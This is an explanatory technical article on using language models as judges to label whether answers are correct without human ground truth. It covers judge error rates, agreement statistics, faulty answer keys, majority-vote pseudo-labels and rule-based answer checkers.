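# Using a Language Model to Label Its Own Task Success Without Ground Truth

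## What a success label is and how it can be wrong

A success label marks a language model's answer to a task as "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers need thousands of these labels, but nobody has labeled most of the answers they collect. So they ask a language model to do it, often the same one that wrote the answers. Some of its labels will be wrong, and those errors will affect whatever the researchers use the labels for.

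The simplest use of success labels is to compute a benchmark score, the share of a model's answers labeled correct. Developers also use them in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers the same question several times, a checker labels each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the answers labeled 1 more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when these labels are wrong. Developers can also use labels to filter training data, keeping only the successful answers. Finally, researchers need labels to study whether a model's confidence tracks its correctness.

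Automatic labels are now routine in research on uncertainty in generated text. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers in this field. In 91% of them an automated method decided what was correct, and in 39% that method was a language model. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automated labels checked them against human judgement. Poor labels can change how confidence measures rank. When Ilia and Aziz ranked seven measures for a small open model on quiz questions, the one that came first under human labels dropped to about sixth, on average, under labelling methods of middling or poor quality.

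Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labelling errors make comparisons between confidence measures noisier but still fair if the errors are unrelated to the measures. If the same factor affects both the errors and the measures, as answer length did in their experiments, some measures look better than they are. They warn in particular against taking the labels and the confidence scores from the same model, because the errors of the two are then likely to be correlated.

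Human rating is slow and expensive, and programs with fixed rules handle open-ended answers poorly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave these reasons for using a model instead when it named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", though it credits an earlier blog post by the same team and concurrent work by others. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the paper's human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. They were voting on which of two chat replies was better, which is a less exact judgment than whether an answer is right.

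### Four ways to obtain a label

Suppose the task is to find a cyclist's average speed over a round trip, riding 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and back at 20 km/h. The ride out takes two hours and the ride back takes three, so the cyclist covers 120 km in five hours, and the correct answer is 24 km/h. It is easy to average the two speeds instead and answer 25 km/h.

If the answer key lists 24, a rule-based checker can label the response. It extracts the final answer, strips the unit and compares the result with the key. It will always reject 25, but it may also reject the correct answer "twenty-four kilometres an hour" if nobody wrote a rule for numbers in words.

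A language model acting as a judge can replace the program. Given the question, the reference answer from the key and the candidate answer, it decides whether the two answers match. The spelled-out number should now pass. But the judge also uses its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often stopped following the reference when it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. When references were swapped at random on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while the newer GPT-5's fell by about two percentage points.

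When there is no answer key, the model can make its own by solving the cycling problem, perhaps several times with a majority vote, and using its result as the reference. If that result is 25 instead of the correct 24, even a careful comparison will label a candidate answer of 25 a success and an answer of 24 a failure.

The remaining option is reference-free judging, which means showing the judge the question and the candidate answer and asking whether the answer is right. The judge then reads the candidate's explanation before it decides, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each in two orders, and it passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately. When they had it solve each problem alone first and then showed it that solution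 as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20.

Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence, but a newer result supports the same conclusion. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compares a judge that scores a shown answer with the same judge under a commit-first rule, which makes it write down its own answer before using the candidate's. In an audit of 128 items, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers under the commit-first rule, far fewer than when it scored the shown answer directly. The judge was able to solve the problems, so at least some of its failures come from how it was asked. A self-judge, the same model that wrote the candidate answer, may also favour its own work.

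| Arrangement | Standard of comparison | What decides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reference, program | 24, from the key | Fixed rules | Marks on the responses |
| Trusted reference, judge | 24, from the key | A language model | Marks on the responses |
| Self-made reference | The model's own result, 24 or 25 | Fixed rules or a language model | Marks and a trusted answer |
| No reference | None | A language model | Marks and a trusted answer |

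All four arrangements are "without ground truth" in the weak sense that nobody has marked the responses. With a trusted reference, though, an independent source has already supplied the right answer, and the only question is whether a given response matches it. With a self-made reference or none, no independent source fixes the right answer, so the model's misunderstanding of the problem can make the label wrong. The two situations call for different precautions. A trusted reference is independent, but it can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming tasks.

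### The error table

Whatever the arrangement, each verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge accepts it** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **The judge rejects it** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Let the abbreviations stand for the number of answers in each cell. The rates that matter are:

- True-positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false-negative rate, FNR, is 1 − TPR.
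- False-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted answers that are in fact correct.
- Discrimination: J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's J.

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its J is 0. A judge that tosses a coin also has a J of 0. A negative J means that the verdicts are worse than chance, and reversing them would make J positive.

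Programs tend to reject correct answers, while judges tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language-model verifier on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. One exception in the review is a trained scoring model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

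TPR and FPR are each calculated from one column of the table, so a change in the mix of correct and wrong answers does not by itself alter them. Precision and plain accuracy use both columns, so they change with the mix. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 belong to the class the judge should pick out. Judge A finds 76% of the 83 and wrongly picks 15% of the rest. Judge B finds 57% and wrongly picks 8%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, mostly because the other class is so large, but A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49.

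Collot and colleagues conclude that the choice should be based on J. Their argument is convincing for comparing the scores of different models, and the next formula shows why. It is less convincing for filtering. If the 83 items were the correct answers of a weak model, 41% of the answers B accepted would be correct, compared with 32% for A, so someone who wants clean training data might reasonably choose B.

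### From error rates to the reported score

What a benchmark report usually prints is the pass rate, the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy. Out of *N* answers, *aN* are correct, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. The other (1 − *a*)*N* are wrong, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

pass rate = *a* · TPR + (1 − *a*) · FPR.

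The relation is much older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and traces the estimate built on it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

In this example, a judge with a respectable-sounding TPR of 0.95 and FPR of 0.20 labels 1,000 answers from models of different strength.

| True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate | Precision |
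|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 35% | 54% |
| 60% | 570 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 65% | 88% |
| 80% | 760 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 855 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 87.5% | 98% |

When the model is right 60% of the time, the judge passes 65% of its answers, and 88% of those passes are correct, which most people would accept. When the model is right only 20% of the time, the same judge passes 35% of its answers, and barely more than half of those passes are correct. The weaker model produces more wrong answers, so the judge has more chances to accept one by mistake. The judge's passes are therefore least reliable where the model is weakest, on the hardest questions or early in training, and researchers often have the fewest other ways to check those cases.

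*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pass rate is too high when *a* is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and too low when *a* is above it. Here that threshold is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.80. The pass rate in the 80% row is therefore exactly right, but only because the 40 wrong answers the judge accepted cancel out the 40 correct answers it rejected.

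Rearranging the formula gives pass rate = FPR + J · *a*. The FPR adds the same amount to every model's score, so subtracting one score from another cancels it and leaves the true gap multiplied by J. The judge in the table has a J of 0.75, so the 40-point gap between the models at 20% and 60% shrinks to 30 points. An improvement of 4 points would show up as 3, which might well be indistinguishable from noise on a small test set. Someone who knows both error rates can also use the formula to calculate *a* from the pass rate.

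There is evidence that TPR and FPR change from one model to the next, contrary to what the analysis above assumes, so error rates measured on one model's answers are a poor guide to another's. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier whose true-negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers got stronger, which means its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Presumably a strong model's errors are harder to spot. If the FPR of the judge in the table also rose to 0.83, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 93%. False rejections in that study varied with difficulty: the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A weak model gives a judge more wrong answers to accept by mistake, but the judge may be able to catch fewer of a strong model's.

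### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample and reporting the share of items on which the two agree. When most of the answers are right, this share makes the judge look better than it is. In the 90% row above, the judge accepts 855 correct answers and rejects 80 wrong ones, so it agrees with the truth on 93.5% of the sample, compared with 90% for a judge that accepts every answer without reading it.

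Cohen's kappa is the standard correction. It is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, if each rater voted independently but kept its own overall share of "correct" verdicts. In the 90% row the truth is "correct" 90% of the time and the judge's verdict 87.5% of the time. By chance both would come out as "correct" on 78.75% of the items and both as "incorrect" on 1.25%, so *p*ₑ is 0.80 and kappa is 0.135 / 0.20, or about 0.68. The judge that accepts everything has a *p*ₑ of 0.90, equal to its observed agreement, and a kappa of zero.

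Correcting for chance agreement noticeably lowers judges' scores. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, where each item pairs two responses and the label rests on objective correctness. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time, but its kappa was 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, reached 95.6% and 0.88, so the correction lowers a strong judge's score much less. On MT-Bench, an older benchmark, the gaps between raw agreement and kappa are wider, at 34 to 41 points, partly because the raw figure leaves out ties.

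Kappa can also mislead in lopsided samples. Between the 60% and 90% rows of the table, the judge's raw agreement rises from 89% to 93.5% but its kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.68, even though its TPR, FPR and J don't change. *AdversaBench* (2026) cites Feinstein and Cicchetti, who described this paradox of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. It occurs because chance agreement approaches observed agreement as one label comes to dominate, which makes kappa drop sharply. Collot and colleagues add that kappa was designed to measure consistency between two raters. They argue that if the human labels count as the truth, one can measure the judge's errors directly, without correcting for chance.

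Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows the direction of a judge's errors. If a judge mislabels 100 of 1,000 answers, the pass rate is ten points too high when all 100 are false acceptances, but exactly right when 50 are false acceptances and 50 are false rejections. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found this problem even on quiz questions with trusted reference answers, which are about as easy to judge as any task. The small model Llama-3 8B agreed with human markers well over 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. Some judges with high raw agreement gave scores that differed from the human scores by 10 to 20 points.

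## Choosing what the answer is compared with

As the cycling problem showed, a wrong reference answer leads to wrong labels no matter how careful the comparison is. Suppose the comparison is perfect and each question has one right answer. The TPR is then the chance that the reference is right when the candidate is right. The FPR is the chance that the reference gives the same wrong answer when the candidate is wrong. If the two give different wrong answers, the candidate correctly fails.

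A reference's independence matters as well as its accuracy. If a reference is right 90% of the time whether or not the candidate is right, and two wrong answers match 10% of the time, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.01. If the same model writes both answers, it might well be wrong again on 70% of the questions where the candidate is wrong, and repeat the same wrong answer in half of those cases, which gives an FPR of 0.35. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the sources below are ordered from most to least independent.

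### A trusted answer key

An answer key usually comes from the people who wrote the questions. Making one is expensive because experts have to solve or check every item, but the same key can then be used to grade any number of candidate answers. Using a key assumes that it is correct and that it lists every answer that should pass.

Comparing answers with a key can cause correct responses to be labeled as failures. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes three problems: questions with several valid readings of which the key allows only one, keys that are wrong, and grading that fails to match a correct response to the key. Some of its examples come from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Many of the faulty keys there treat depreciation or percentage growth as linear, so a model that compounds the rate correctly gets a failing label.

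Estimates of how common this is vary a lot. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels across ten standard test sets, and errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. It also reports an audit of the 15 benchmark sets used to test the model, which removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). The rate ranged from 0.6% on AraDiCE-Culture to 18.2% on MedAraBench. Some of the faults were in the question rather than the answer key, including about half of those in the Arabic version of GSM8K.

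Answer keys seem to be less accurate for harder material. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. It verified 668, revised and then verified another 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. The corrections raised the measured accuracy of eight leading models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty problem or answer. Gupta and Joshi report an error rate of about 20% for PRM800K, a training dataset that labels individual steps in mathematical solutions.

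Their review also reports a finding from Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, that 16.4% of a set of supposedly wrong answers were correct. An earlier team had collected a small model's answers to mathematics problems and kept those that failed against the key, to train on entirely wrong data. Zhu and Kang checked a random 20 of these and found that eight were right. They then asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem, used a program to compare the "wrong" answers with the longer list, and had GPT-5 look for matches that the program missed. After refining GPT-5's instructions twice, they found no judging errors in a fresh sample of 100. The key was incomplete for 9.0% of the data, and failures to recognise equivalent answers brought the total to 16.4%.

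That figure is the share of *rejected* answers that were correct, not the share of keys that are wrong, and it depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and wrong answers never happen to match them. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, 525 of every 1,000 answers are rejected, and 25 of those (about 5%) are correct. If its true accuracy is 98%, 69 are rejected, and 49 of those (71%) are correct. An answer key that was good enough for the models of a few years ago can therefore be nearly useless for studying a strong model's remaining failures.

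The same study reports a worse figure outside mathematics. Zhu and Kang took 600 items from BIRD, a dataset in which a model translates a question into a database query. One author proposed corrections and another checked them, and they changed 372 of the items (62%). Answer keys like these are hard to write because ordinary language is ambiguous, and I would not expect a key for any task of this kind to be accurate unless a second person had checked it.

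An efficient way to find wrong answer keys is to check items where a capable model confidently disagrees with the key, because errors are concentrated there. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, did this by checking questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. This method can't find items where the model and the key share a mistake. It also left about 95 counting or listing items unresolved, because a capable system disagreed with the key but the reviewers could not prove the key wrong. The overall error rate remains unknown too, as the paper acknowledges. Estimating it requires checking a random sample as well.

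### An answer from a stronger model

If there is no answer key, a more capable model can write one. The researcher gives it the question without the candidate answer, stores its final answer, and compares the candidates with that. This takes one call per question, or a few, however many candidates there are. The researcher assumes that the stronger model is right on these questions and that any mistakes it makes differ from the candidate's.

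Some references that look human are partly model-generated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people supplied the ground truth for only 15 of the 54 directories in its benchmark. The researchers tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human scores on average, then used it to label the other 39. On most of the benchmark, a good result therefore means agreement with that model.

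*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a language-model agent, run five times, to audit the test set of MedCalc, whose answers rest partly on values that GPT-4 extracted from patient notes. The audit flagged 279 of 1,047 answers, or 26.6%, as likely errors. In one, GPT-4 may have confused haemoglobin with albumin and produced a value that no living patient could have. Other errors came from faulty code or from questions that the notes could not answer. Because a model flagged them, these are only suspected errors, but physicians agreed with the agent in all seven of the reviews they did.

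Whether a model-written reference is safe also depends on what its errors do to the labels. Zhu and Kang could tolerate mistakes by GPT-5 Pro because they only wanted to remove correct answers from a set of wrong ones, so a mistaken addition to the key at worst lost them a data point. When the key is used to label successes, each wrong answer added to it can let an incorrect candidate pass.

The approach stops working well when the candidate comes from one of the best models. Suppose the reference model is right on 90% of questions. A better model, right on 95%, would score about 86% against it if their errors were independent and their wrong answers never coincided. A copy of the reference model that always repeated its answers would score 100%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting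 the judge's bias with a few trusted labels can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The theorem covers model judgments in general, and comparing answers with a model-written reference produces such judgments, so I think the limit applies here too.

Taking the reference from a different model family probably helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that this bias makes stronger models more effective at checking other families' work. The experiments tested verifying solutions rather than writing references, but models that reason alike seem likely to produce the same wrong answers too.

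### The model's own separate answer

A judge can also write its own reference. It solves the question in a fresh context, without seeing the candidate, and then it or a program compares the candidate with the result. This requires one extra solution per question. The method relies on the assumption that models are better at solving a problem than at recognising whether a given solution is right. That is weaker than assuming the model can solve the problem reliably, so the method may be useful even when a model judges its own answers.

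There is decent evidence that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, contrary to the common intuition that checking is easier. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports this for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions.

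*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers. The passage contained everything they needed, so a lack of relevant facts could not explain poor judging. The models were more accurate at answering than at judging on three of four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, where a question requires combining several facts. While judging, the models put three to five times less attention (the weight a model gives to earlier text as it writes) on the passage than while answering, and very little on the candidate answer. Further training did not remove the asymmetry. Training the models to answer made them accept too many answers when judging, and training them to judge made their answers worse.

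These comparisons can mislead because a self-judge that accepts every answer has a judging accuracy equal to its answering accuracy. A self-judge can therefore score below its answering accuracy and still give informative verdicts. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 gives the right verdict only 88% of the time, but its J is 0.60.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested self-made references directly in *Do Before You Judge*. They had 11 models judge answers on 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple-choice exams and writing. Three other models, mostly weaker ones, wrote the answers. For each question, they recorded whether the judge could solve it and whether it judged the answer correctly, then calculated the correlation between the two.

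This correlation needs to be corrected for whether the candidate answer was right. The judges accepted too many answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average depending on the model, so their verdicts tended to be right whenever the candidate was right. Candidates are also more often right on easy questions, which the judge can solve too. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which holds the candidate's correctness fixed. With ordinary step-by-step judging, it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset and never above 0.5, so a judge that could solve a question was only slightly more likely to judge it well.

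When the judge received its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. For Mistral Large 2 on GSM8K, it rose from 0.06 to 0.59.

I think this result is useful but less impressive than it sounds. A judge that faithfully follows its own reference will give a right verdict whenever that reference is right, so the correlation has to rise, whether or not the verdicts improve overall. The higher correlation is useful because it lets one choose a judge by how well it answers. The relevant measure of quality is the judges' F1 score, which combines precision with TPR. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the self-made reference improved F1 once the judge's own accuracy was above roughly 50%. Below that threshold, too many of the judge's own mistakes carry over into the labels. Lin and colleagues caution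 that the threshold will differ on other datasets.

Lin and colleagues found a weak correlation between solving and judging on single questions, which is where labels are needed. When they compared whole models, the better solvers were mostly the better judges. This agrees with *Variation in Verification*, which tested 15 models on 12 benchmarks and found that better solvers are generally better verifiers. *Variation in Verification* also found that this relationship changes with problem difficulty.

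A self-judge has a harder task than the judges in Lin and colleagues' study, where the candidate and the reference came from different models. When one model writes both, the second answer is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, which raises the FPR for the reason given at the start of this section. I expect a self-made reference to catch careless slips, which vary between attempts, but to miss a consistent misunderstanding.

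### The majority answer among many samples

One can sample many answers and use the most common one as the reference, instead of trusting a single attempt. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 responses to each question, extracted the final answers, and used the most frequent as the label, even if no more than half of the responses gave it. Responses that match the label count as correct and all others as incorrect. Sampling takes a lot of compute if the responses are generated only for the vote. If they are also the answers to be labelled, as in *TTRL*, the vote adds almost no compute, but the reference is then the least independent of all, because each answer counts toward the vote that labels it.

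Using the majority answer as the reference relies on it being right, which it often isn't. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, the majority was wrong on 25.85% of the problems in MATH-500 and 73.33% of those in AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition. The labels can still be mostly right. Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of a run on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the labels were.

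For example, suppose the true answer is 7 and eight samples give 5, 5, 9, 3, 2, 7, 4 and 6. The most common answer is 5, so the reference is wrong.

| Sampled answer | 5 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, with 5 as the reference | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Is the label right? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

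Five of the eight labels are right, because 9, 3, 2, 4 and 6 are wrong answers that also differ from the wrong reference. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In general, if the majority answer is wrong, the only mislabelled samples are those that gave the majority answer and those that gave the true one. With *m* as the share of samples giving the majority answer and *c* as the share giving the correct answer,

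label accuracy = 1 − *m* − *c*.

Here that is 1 − 2/8 − 1/8, or 5/8. If the majority answer is right, all the labels are right. *TTRL* reports a correct majority on 37% of questions and a label accuracy of 92%. The questions with a correct majority contribute 37 points of that accuracy, so about 87% of the labels on the other questions must have been right. That is possible only if the answers were very scattered, and the most frequent answer did make up just 16.6% of the model's predictions.

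But the 92% makes the vote look more useful than it was. In the main evaluation in *TTRL*, the untrained model got about 13% of its AIME 2024 answers right, so marking every answer "incorrect" would have given about 87% right labels without a vote. In the example with eight samples, blanket rejection would have beaten the vote by seven right labels to five. The vote there rejected the only correct answer and accepted two wrong ones, which means a TPR of 0, an FPR of 2/7 and a J of −0.29. On any question where the majority answer is wrong, the vote rejects every correct answer and accepts only wrong ones, so the lucky hits are all rejections of wrong answers.

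The labels become much less accurate when many samples share the same wrong answer. If the correct answer is still 7 but the samples are 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 9, only the label on the 9 is right. Label accuracy drops to one in eight, even though the model found the correct answer twice as often as before. Problems with a tempting shortcut produce this pattern. In the earlier cycling problem, for instance, a model that averages the two speeds gets 25 km/h every time.

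More samples don't help with this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. Either the sample was unlucky and missed the answer that the model gives most often, or the model's most frequent answer is itself wrong. For the simple case of two possible answers, let *ρ* be the chance that a single sample is correct and *n* the number of samples. The chance that the vote misses the model's more frequent answer is at most

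exp(−2*n*(*ρ* − ½)²).

With 64 samples and *ρ* = 0.7, this bound is about 0.6%, so the vote is almost certainly right. With *ρ* = 0.3 the bound is the same, but the wrong answer is now the more frequent one, so the vote is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. With only 16 samples, the correct answer would have a somewhat better chance of winning by accident.

Strong agreement is not a reliable sign of correctness either. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on its own majority labels, and its samples became almost unanimous while the majority answers stayed almost entirely wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens in a loop, as training rewards a popular wrong answer and so makes it more popular. The labels in *TTRL* looked good because the errors were scattered, and that scatter can therefore disappear as a model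 changes. In another run, cited by Gupta and Joshi, label accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats majority labels as reliable only while the correct answer is the majority answer, which seems to me the safer rule.

### Which source to use

| Source of the reference | Main cost | Assumption | Best suited to |
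|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted key | Expert time for each question | The key is right and complete | Published scores and comparisons between models |
| Stronger model | One or a few calls per question | It is right, and its errors differ from the candidate's | Large unlabelled sets answered by a clearly weaker model |
| The judge's own answer | One extra solution per question | It solves better than it judges | Questions it usually gets right, when no stronger model is available |
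| Majority answer | Many samples per question | The right answer is the most common | Questions with short answers that the model usually gets right, when the samples already exist |

Even a small trusted answer key is worth using to test a stronger model's answers, or the majority's, before relying on them for the unlabelled questions. A few hundred questions are enough to see roughly how often those answers are right. The test questions have to be about as difficult as the unlabelled ones, because a majority vote that does well on MATH-500 can fail on most of AIME.

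The choice of reference also depends on how the labels will be used. When they are used to filter training data, false acceptances are the harmful errors. A majority vote is then a poor reference for hard questions even when its overall label accuracy is high, because most of that accuracy may come from rejections. In research on confidence, a majority vote risks the correlated errors that Santilli and colleagues warned about, because a common measure of a model's confidence is how often its samples agree, and the vote uses the same agreement to decide what is correct. Such research needs a trusted answer key, or at least a reference from a different model.

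## Extracting the answer and forgiving differences of format

Once there is a reference answer, a program can compare thousands of candidates with it using very little compute, but it has to find the answer in each candidate and recognise it despite differences of format. For example, the key for the cycling problem lists 24, while a candidate may be a page of working that ends "so the cyclist averages 24 km/h". The rules for finding and matching answers determine which differences the program ignores. Making them stricter lowers the FPR but raises the FNR.

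### How a rule-based checker works

The program first has to find the final answer, so researchers usually ask the model to mark it, either with a phrase such as "Final Answer:" or with the command that draws a box in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. If a response gives the correct answer, 24 km/h, in its last sentence but leaves out the marker, the program finds nothing to compare and marks the response wrong. A looser rule that takes the last number in the response would find this answer, but it would also take 24 from "The average speed is 25 km/h, slightly more than 24" and mark that wrong response correct.

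Next the program removes the text around the answer, such as the box, an introductory phrase, variable names and units. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that fail at about this point. In one, the key for a line in space is "x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t" and the model leaves out the names of the coordinates. In the other, the key is 4.9 J and the model answers 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of energy. A program that ignored units would accept the second answer, but it would also accept "24 m/s" for the cyclist.

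The program then normalises both answers by rewriting them in one standard form, for example without spaces and with a single way of writing fractions. Programmers can easily forget a case. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that two settings of a popular checker accept one half as a LaTeX fraction but reject the same fraction with a full stop after it. Deleting all punctuation would fix this, but would also turn 2.4 into 24.

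The simplest way to compare the extracted answer with the key is to require identical strings. This rejects {3, 1} when the key is {1, 3}, although order doesn't matter in a set. Sorting the elements first solves this, but it would also make the point (5, 2) match the point (2, 5). Exact matching also fails on multiple-choice questions when the key is "B" and the response gives the text of option B instead of the letter. Accepting any response that contains that text fixes this, but also accepts responses that mention option B only to rule it out.

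If the strings differ, the program tries to read both as numbers. An answer of 0.5 can then match a key of 1/2, but only if the program can evaluate fractions. If the program tries every answer both as written and divided by 100, it will match 50% with a key of 0.5, but it will also wrongly accept a plain 50. Rounded decimals need a tolerance, which the next section covers.

The last comparison is symbolic. A computer algebra library such as SymPy parses both answers as formulas, subtracts one from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. This fails if the library can't parse the notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a counting problem whose key is a symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. The model wrote the same quantity as *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, and the checker rejected it.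 Symbolic comparison can also be too lenient. If the task is to factorise *x*² − 1, a response that merely repeats *x*² − 1 passes because it is algebraically equal to the key, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1).

In the simplest design, an answer passes if any of the three comparisons succeeds, so adding a comparison can only raise the pass rate. To limit this effect, the checker in *Omni-R1* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reasoning with images, relies on the most dependable comparison that applies, preferring numbers, then formulas, then text.

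Some of the conflicts above disappear if the key records each answer's type, because the program can then sort the elements of a set but keep the coordinates of a point in their original order. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of difficult physics problems, divides its reference answers into nine types, including numbers, equations, intervals, ordered tuples and short phrases, and applies a different rule to each. Even these rules miss most of the answers that a judge would accept, as the figures below show.

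### Testing checkers on rewritten answers

Measuring a checker's false negative rate normally requires someone to mark a sample of answers. Xin avoided this by using each of 4,990 reference answers as a key and a rewritten version of it as the candidate answer. Some rewrites preserved the meaning, for example by adding a space or a full stop, or by replacing a fraction with an unreduced one, so any rejection of them was a false negative. Others changed the meaning, to test for false positives. The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite in 14 groups and produced 307,420 verdicts.

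Xin tested four checkers. The first two were settings of Math-Verify, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face, with one reading LaTeX and the other reading only plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and the fourth was a cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then formulas in SymPy. The table covers the meaning-preserving rewrites that each checker claims to handle.

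| Checker | Pairs tested | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted when it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |

A perfect checker would accept every pair. The acceptance rates Xin reports, from 53.8% to 95.2%, are based on different numbers of pairs, although Xin describes them as a comparison on identical inputs. Xin excused each checker from rewrites outside its stated scope. The string normaliser, for example, did not have to handle sets or unreduced fractions. Xin reports the rejection rates for the excluded pairs separately, so they can be added back. On all 31,266 pairs, the plain setting of Math-Verify accepts about 42%, while the string normaliser and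 the cascade each accept about 87%. The gap between the best and worst checkers is then slightly wider than Xin reports.

The ranking at the top also depends on artificial answers. Xin generated 2,000 of the reference answers because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in the mathematics datasets that supplied the rest. Without the artificial answers, the cascade moves ahead of the string normaliser, accepting 88.3% against 87.8%. The plain setting of Math-Verify is still far behind, at 57.5%.

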